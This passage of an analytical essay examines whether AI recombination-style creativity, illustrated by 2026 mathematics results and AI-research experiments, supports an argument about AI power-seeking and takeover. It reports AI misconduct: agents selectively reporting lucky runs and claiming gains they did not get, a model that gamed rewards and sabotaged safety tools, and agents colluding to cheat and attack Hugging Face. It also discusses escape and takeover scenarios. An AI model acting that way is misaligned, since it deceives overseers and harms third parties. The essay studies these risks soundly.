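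This sameness somewhat weakens the third view, because it adds to doubts that many copies of one model could replace a community of inventors. Random strings like those in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments might make the copies' output more varied, but nobody has shown that this works on realistic problems.

Similar ideas may also go with similar mistakes, which would matter when one model checks another's work. Suppose each of three models misses 10 percent of the flaws in a set of proposals. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 0.1 percent of the time:

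0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But suppose that half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three would then miss about 5 percent of the flaws, which is 50 times as many, and a fourth model of the same kind would hardly help.

These figures are hypothetical. KOMBINE measured how similar the models' inventions were, not how similar their errors were, and models with similar inventions could still make different mistakes. Until somebody measures the errors directly, a developer who wants an independent check has some reason to choose a model from another company, and more reason to include people.

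## How far recombination has taken AI in mathematics and AI research

In a controlled study, researchers know which parts a model has learned, but the problems are small. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which had no published answers to copy. For some of these results, experts can say what the system combined. Premise 2 also depends on whether the same abilities work in AI research.

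### Three routes to a hard result

In June 2026, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, described three possibilities for what it would look like if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*).

The proof might link two fields. Sanderson described how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery, who was studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, showed a formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson recognised it from the mathematics of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A system with knowledge of both subjects could find such a similarity without two people having to meet.

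The proof might instead require developing a new theory, which Sanderson compared to building a mountain. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The known proof depends on a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of both before anyone could ask how they were connected.

Or a system might just work harder than people can and produce a very long chain of reasoning with no new theory in it. Sanderson called this "raw hustle" and thought people might learn little from the result.

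Linking two fields is clearly recombination, and a long chain of known steps is at least made of existing parts. A new theory looks more like Boden's transformational creativity, though the difference is not sharp. In his interview with Sanderson, Patel suggested that general relativity came from connecting special relativity with the geometry of curved spaces. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed new theories and then a link between them.

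The main results of 2026 sort as follows:

| Result | Date in 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | Spring | Link between two fields |
| Unit distance conjecture | May | Link between two fields |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September | Unclear |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | October | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Unclear, though the proof is extremely long |
| Invariant subspace problem | December | Unclear, though the proof is very short |

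### Two links between fields

Problem 1196 is one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 divides 12. Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up

1 / (a · ln a)

for every member a. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, this sum cannot be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman had proved a limit of about 1.399.

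Liam Price then gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The method uses a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present position. Here the process starts at a very large number and keeps dividing by a power of a prime. The chance of moving from n to n/d is

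Λ(d) / ln n

where Λ is the von Mangoldt function. Λ(d) equals ln p if d is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, the process can divide by 2, 3 or 4. It moves to 6 with probability ln 2 / ln 12, or about 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44, and to 3 with probability 0.28.

Every number the process visits divides all the numbers it visited earlier. It can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. With a suitable starting point, the chance of visiting a large number a is about 1/(a · ln a). Adding these chances gives Erdős's sum, so the sum can't be much more than 1.

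The mathematician Terence Tao said at the time that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between Markov processes and how whole numbers break up into factors. He thought this would be a contribution "well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". In May 2026, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, by Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Tao, Lichtman and Price, supported his view. The paper used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of one that specialists had regarded as a unifying theorem for the area.

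Alexeev and colleagues write that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, although both the von Mangoldt function and Markov chains are older than that paper. An accompanying blog post, also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, describes the technique as very natural in retrospect and notes that many earlier arguments had involved a different Markov chain without using the idea explicitly. As with Euclid and curved geometry, the materials were available, but nobody had combined them in the right way until an AI model did. People did some of the work of turning the combination into a general method, since Alexeev and colleagues say only that the model's output suggested the method.

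Erdős also proposed the unit distance conjecture. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four pairs exactly one unit apart. Pushing the square over until it forms two equilateral triangles gives five. He conjectured that for n points the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and eventually stays below n¹⁺ᶜ for any fixed c above zero. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs.

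Ord called the disproof impressive in a July interview with Wiblin. He said that it connected two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related, so mathematicians could now bring ideas from one to the other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who said later that month that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but did not think any human should get credit for the solution. That is a fair description of recombination, since people produced the mathematics and the model worked out how to combine it.

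By June, Patel was asking AI for something harder than connections between fields, such as posing good problems or inventing new kinds of mathematical object, and he admitted to Sanderson that he was moving the goalposts. Sanderson expected most of the useful progress over the next five years to still come from connecting fields, because a couple of successes had hardly exhausted the possible connections.

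### Proofs whose route is unclear

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to an account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relayed in the forum thread *anaguma's Shortform*, he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

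Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex. If it had, some of the parts the model combined could have been theirs. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own. These accounts do not describe the key idea in either proof, so we cannot tell whether it came from another field, a new theory or long calculation.

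The October result concerns two problems in theoretical computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and simple methods take about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and simple methods take about n³ steps. Many results in the field assume that no method can do substantially better on these problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

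For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, which programmers will not notice. The result matters because so much research relied on the belief that no such saving was possible.

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. One version of it is that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. That probability gives about 78,630 primes up to one million, and the actual count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for larger limits n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is one million.

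The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid. Alpöge also posted an outline in English, but experts could not make sense of it.

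Alpöge's proof could contain a new theory or an unexpected link, even if at first sight it is the raw hustle that Sanderson described. Lean proofs spell out many steps that a paper would leave to the reader, so such an idea could be hidden among the 17 million lines. In a March 2026 interview, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If that expectation is right, somebody should eventually find one or the other in the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks it will probably take mathematicians years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

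It is also unclear how much of the proof to attribute to Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that, unlike other recent results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The proof of December 2 is far shorter. It concerns the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, or rules for transforming vectors. When we rotate a ball about an axis, the axis stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a part of the space invariant. For decades they had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space leaves some smaller closed subspace invariant. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Claude answered no with a five-page paper that constructs an operator with no such subspace.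 Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

A five-page proof is a fairly short chain of reasoning, although Claude may have tried many constructions before finding one that worked. Nobody has yet explained publicly whether the construction borrows from another field.

Premise 1 is about results, so uncertainty about how AI reaches them makes little difference to it. Nor can anyone safely say that hard problems will stay unsolved for long. In a talk that Williams described in November as recent, Tao guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, a group of skilled forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

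The routes matter for what AI can do next. Links between fields and long proofs can keep producing results wherever people have already developed the theories and stated the problems. If Alpöge's proof turned out to contain a new theory, it would be the first good evidence that AI can open new fields, which Ord doubts. OpenAI's release of 706 significant results in October does not help settle that question, because any of the three routes could produce a large number of solved problems.

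### Tests of AI research

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had long called such a proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams points out that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof might not extend much beyond mathematics and coding. Studies of AI research test more directly whether it does, with mixed results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by the research group Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published a training method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI took two models that had never seen the paper and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

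On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. The method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that. Most of its gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

When they made no progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, a form of search that selects for luck. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Both models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

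Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer needed to come up with the idea themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, which suggests that having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with less clearly defined questions. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call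 this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was the highest or joint highest of the four separate ratings for each paper, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', but dropped them after getting negative results on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

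So the weakness was mostly in deciding which ideas deserved more work, which is the selector's job. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

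### Acceleration at Anthropic

People can benefit from AI without handing over a whole project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could share its broad conclusions freely.

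According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

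In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger increase in research work, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. Suppose computing power used to account for a share c of progress. Then to double the total, progress in methods must speed up by

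(2 − c) / (1 − c)

That is 2.5 times if c is one third and 3 times if c is one half, which matches Cotra's estimate. She then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

speed of finding methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

If only the research work increases, it must grow 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra considers all of this very uncertain, and METR's lower estimates would imply far less.

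A tenfold speedup is hard to explain if AI helps only with routine work. If a researcher spends a share u of their time on tasks that AI does not speed up, they can become at most 1/u times as fast, even if AI makes everything else instant. A tenfold speedup therefore requires u to be at most a tenth. Either researchers at Anthropic spent very little time choosing questions and judging results, or AI helps with those too, or the true figure is well below ten. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found make the last possibility more likely, though their agents worked alone, whereas experts direct Anthropic's.

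In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be generous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it could be automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, but the open-ended part probably is harder.

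### What cheap checking explains

AI has done much better on famous theorems than on a modest new training method. One likely reason is that mathematical results can be checked. During training, a checker can identify which attempts the system should learn from. When the system works on an open problem, the checker can pick out a success from thousands of failures.

Suppose a system finds a correct argument once in 1,000 tries. Then 5,000 tries give it about a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Checking all 5,000 costs $50 if each check costs one cent, but $5 million if each check needs a $1,000 training run. Training runs also give noisy scores, which is how Sol and Fable 5 could make useless methods look better.

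The same divide appears in AI research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have beaten human experts on several tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as training small language models more efficiently and using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. The agents failed at deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to start again, and no program can score those decisions as they are made.

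New theories may take far longer to check. Sanderson's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied equations by examining how certain expressions change when their variables swap places, but he did not solve the problem he was working on. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula like the one for quadratics. Évariste Galois then looked for the symmetries behind such results, but the academy rejected his papers and he died young. Joseph Liouville saw value in his notes about twenty years later, and Camille Jordan produced something like the modern theory about twenty years after that. In the twentieth century, physicists used group theory to predict quarks.

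A system rewarded only for solving an open problem would have learned nothing from Galois, because Abel had already solved the most obvious one. In the same conversation, Patel, like Ord, linked having a benchmark for a skill to being able to train it.

Tao had made a similar argument in March, in an interview with Patel published as *Terence Tao*. He thought AI had made producing ideas almost effortless and left science with the problem of checking them. A good theory can also score badly at first. Copernicus's model, with the planets going round the sun, was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted their positions less accurately until Johannes Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses. Tao added that an idea's value depends partly on what later people do with it, so developers may never be able to train for it as they do for narrower problems. He said this before any of the proofs described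 above, but they do not contradict him, because all of them answered questions that people had already asked.

Checking is also getting cheaper outside mathematics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in studies of government policies. Early reasoning models from 18 months earlier had found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one model found 99 percent in the part of the test where each paper had a single error. The cost of finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

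However, a paper can be free of errors and still not be worth writing, and good criticism does not always improve it. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Ease of checking therefore explains much of the gap between mathematics and AI research, but these agents also made poor use of the checks they had.

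### What this implies for an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how far AI could improve itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and human data. In the scenario they dispute, better AI systems would use the chips more efficiently, find further improvements and perhaps fit ten years of progress into six months. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said the evidence so far is too weak to give this scenario a high probability. His median date for full automation is 2040.

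Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will automate the whole AI research process in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that, because the automated researchers would work on them. This partly answers the studies of current agents, since poor judgement about research is also a weakness that researchers could try to fix. But they would have to fix it before research was fully automated, while people still did the judging.

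METR's findings give Kokotajlo some support, because they show AI research speeding up before agents can manage open-ended projects alone. They do not show whether the acceleration can last, which Erdil doubts. As in the growth models of Weitzman and others, that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to offset the easy ones running out.

Ord said in July that an explosion was unlikely but credible, depending largely on what kind of work AI progress needs. If researchers can reach very advanced AI by making small changes and keeping whatever scores better, growth could be explosive. But they may need rare creative ideas, which current models have not shown they can supply. His examples of such ideas are connectionism, the idea of building intelligence out of networks of simple units, and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression.

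The evidence of acceleration is also strongest for small improvements, since METR measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks. The Epoch AI test comes closer to measuring new ideas, but SDPO is a much smaller advance than connectionism. Even if models learned to find methods like SDPO, Ord's question could remain open.

Ord's median date was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Even an intelligence explosion might not produce a system that was immediately good at everything. He compared the system that might result to a brilliant new graduate, who would still need between six months and 20 years to do various senior jobs well. Copies could pool their experience, but running a large company may require living through events that have not happened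 yet, and recombination cannot supply those. This delay matters for premise 5 only if taking power requires that kind of experience, and breaking into computer systems, for example, probably does not.

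## Where goals and power-seeking would come from

The results in mathematics and AI research concern what systems can do, which is the subject of premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 to 5 depend more on what a system would try to do. That is harder to say if the system's ability comes from recombination, because a process that combines ideas need not have a goal. Gwern's daydreaming loop, for example, picks its concepts at random, so any goal it has must come from another part of the system.

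### Four places for a goal

Imagine a company that uses a language model to look for new drugs by joining findings from different papers, as Swanson did. A goal could enter at several points:

| Where the goal is | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The selector | A second model keeps the ideas most likely to make money | As long as the company uses that criterion |
| The user's request | A chemist asks for a treatment for Raynaud's | Until the model has answered |
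| The agent program, meaning the code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its answers | The program keeps ordering experiments until one succeeds | Until the program reaches its target or someone stops it |
| Training | Rewards for high scores leave the model inclined to seek them in every task | Until developers retrain the model |

The last column matters because premise 4 depends on lasting goals. A user can replace the goal in a request by asking for something else, but a goal from training would be in every copy of the model, whatever users asked for, and perhaps without anyone knowing. Premise 3 is therefore mainly about training, although a careless request or a badly chosen selector can also give a system a goal that nobody intended.

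### The case for a harmless generator

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have described language models as simulators. Developers first train such a model to predict text, which depicts people with many different goals. The model can write a smuggler's plan and the customs officer's plan for catching him. It has no stake in either plan, and both characters disappear when the scene ends. This stage of training also gives the model no practice at influencing the world, because its predictions never change the text it is given next.

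On this view, the agent is a character in the text, and a model can be very capable without sharing the character's goals. This is reassuring about the model, but the character's plans could still be dangerous, because a good plan for smuggling, for example, works equally well whether or not its author wants it to succeed.

Developers then train models further with reinforcement learning. A system trained with rewards won't necessarily want rewards, though many people have assumed it will. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, but the robot may never come to value the button. If it cared about tidiness, it might even avoid pressing the button itself, since that would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

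This argument rules out assuming one particular goal, but a system could still have many others. A robot that cares about tidiness, for example, might pursue it in ways its trainer would hate. Unlike the robot, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about getting them.

One experiment suggests that training can have much wider effects than the developers intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model learned to game its rewards, and it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

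The time horizon of a learned goal may matter as much as its content. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts a model that seeks reward over a whole task with one that seeks the best return on its current action. The two would normally behave alike and be equally useful, so developers would have trouble telling from everyday behavior which one they had trained. But Redwood thinks the second might be less likely to try to take over.

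### Asking for a plan that works

Even a generator that wants nothing may be dangerous if people ask it for effective plans. Veedrac argues this through a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). Someone has built a language model that has no wants or memory and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. They ask it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When they ask for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

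That code is an agent program, and its goal came from the user. The model could write it without any hidden motive, by combining the facts that language models can write programs and that computers can run them into a plan that might produce more paperclips. This looks like ordinary recombination, though Veedrac does not call it that.

In the story, the user declines to run the code. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The programs might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders. In the worst version, they start rewriting the programs that call them and spread across the available computers, and then the best-organised branch shuts down the rest.

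Veedrac attributes the danger to "optimality", which here means being very good at finding answers that work. Agents are dangerous because they are answers that work so well. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could recommend calling a different model. Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view, in which search is central. The model in the story was found by a search during training, but Veedrac does not assume that it searches while it answers. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the search claim, but it still depends on the results claim, because the programs have to work.

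The story depends on what counts as a "better" way. A model that has learned what people usually mean when they ask for paperclips would keep recommending a shop. The philosopher David Thorstad tested a similar case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

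This is some evidence that language models understand unstated limits. But rejecting an obvious atrocity in conversation is much easier than respecting every unstated limit during a task that takes days.

### Relentlessness

In *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, Raymond Arnold, who runs problem-solving workshops, proposes a different name for the dangerous quality. A relentless system keeps trying after it fails. A resourceful one looks for many possible resources and uses them in unusual ways, and a creative one can look at a situation so differently that it thinks of whole new types of approach.

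Arnold thinks that language models do difficult work without being very relentless, because they know a great deal and are good at finding "useful connections between stuff you want and stuff they know". That is close to a definition of recombination. If he is right, a system could be very good at recombination without being relentless, and developers could try to build systems like that. He suggests using narrow systems that simply know how to do particular tasks, and another system that isn't especially relentless to choose between them.

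His example of the danger is Sable, a fictional AI in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable's developers train it to keep trying new approaches and also not to escape. While working on hard mathematics problems, it develops new ways of thinking because they help with the mathematics. The training against escape does not cover thoughts in this new form. Sable tries so many ways of thinking that it finds a way around the training without looking for one.

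Suppose each new approach a system tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting around some restriction, whether by accident or on purpose. A system that gives up after ten approaches has about a 1 percent chance of getting around it, while one that tries 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how persistence could make one system much more dangerous than another with the same goal and restriction.

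Several readers replied to Arnold that relentlessness is easy to add, because an agent program can keep calling the model. They thought models mainly lacked the ability to judge which attempts deserve more work, a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues also found. A bigger difficulty for the proposal is that hard problems often require persistence. Arnold attributes to Yudkowsky the argument that a system without relentlessness would eventually get stuck, and that somebody would then build one that didn't.

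### What the critics of instrumental convergence reject

Premise 4 is that most goals give a system reasons to seek power. If most tasks gave it no such reasons, a relentless system with a harmless task would still be fairly safe. Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, reject different versions of this premise.

Thorstad separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
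- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, and he argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

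Some of those arguments start from the difficulty of giving a system the right goals. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal is not enough to make a system seek power. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. Many recorded cases of badly learned goals come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests that the keys opened.

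Others rely on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a small version of it, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. Shutting down gets the top reward in two of them, and staying on can get it in the other four. Staying on is therefore better under most assignments, and the majority grows as staying on offers more options. From results like this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

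Thorstad points out that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to help humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland has more options than anywhere else, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

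Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about which reward assignment an agent will have by counting the possible ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, but he is no more likely to commit one.

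In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks which choices would be rational, instead of which things would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. He grants that a superintelligent agent could want anything, and supposes that its desires are drawn at random. If the agent has only two options, its desires are equally likely to favour either. In more complicated decisions, he finds three biases.

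The agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that give it more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and it can take today's or wait for another. Taking today's is best only if it is the agent's favourite, so the agent waits nine times out of ten. The agent also often prefers to keep its present desires. In a simple case, it would choose A if its desires changed, but could choose A or B if it kept them. If we draw the values of these three possible results independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

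None of these is the same as wanting to survive or to gather resources. Gallow describes a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which a surviving agent faces the same choice again. An agent that favoured further choices might well choose the roulette. Plans for seizing power may offer more choices but also leave more to chance. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of his draft, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the item Gallow finds most plausible, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

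| Claim | Thorstad | Gallow |
|---|---|---|
| Power would be useful for many goals | Does not dispute it | Finds it true but trivial on some definitions of power, and less clear on others |
| Intelligent agents are likely to pursue power | Thinks it harder to show, but is not mainly attacking it | Rejects it if their desires are random |
| They would pursue it to the point of catastrophe | Argues that the leading arguments do not establish it | Thinks the biases he found support it weakly at best |

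Both critics show that we can't predict a catastrophe while knowing almost nothing about a system's goals. But companies don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and access to other machines would help with many of those. Premise 4 is easier to defend if it is about the goals developers and users actually give AI systems. Gallow himself calls for empirical work on what goals AI systems are likely to have.

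Recombination probably makes this narrower premise more worrying. An agent can only use the means it thinks of, and a more inventive agent would think of more ways that someone else's computer could help it reach its goals.

### Cleverness and power

Premise 5 is that such systems could succeed against us. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) doubts that they would do so mainly by being clever. Patel observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks people become powerful mostly by having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. Training a model to be excellent at coding does not obviously give it authority or trust.

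Inventiveness helps groups gain power more than it helps individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects firms run by AI to outcompete everyone else in the normal ways of capitalism, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. He does not deny that AI could seek power.

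A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of a model could cooperate. The same system could also combine a physicist's understanding of technology with a politician's understanding of people. Patel's own example supports this reply. If a country full of inventors can become powerful, a large group of inventive copies might too. The copies would lack legal authority at first, but Patel's automated firms would have some because people would have given it to them. His forecast is a reason to take seriously the version of premise 5 in which people hand over control.

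### Agents that did not stop

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Instead, they used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, in order to trick or tamper with it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

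In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions that Claude had taken on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

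These incidents are strong evidence of persistence. Arnold thought models were bad at it, but the investigators called the main model in the OpenAI case the "highly-persistent internal model". Some agents also sought login credentials and shared computing infrastructure, the sort of means that premise 4 predicts, when only a test result was at stake. GPT-4o's answer about tumours is therefore less reassuring, because a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it when a task is difficult. However, the incidents fall far short of Thorstad's catastrophic claim, because the agents were trying to get a good score and showed no sign of seeking permanent control over anyone.

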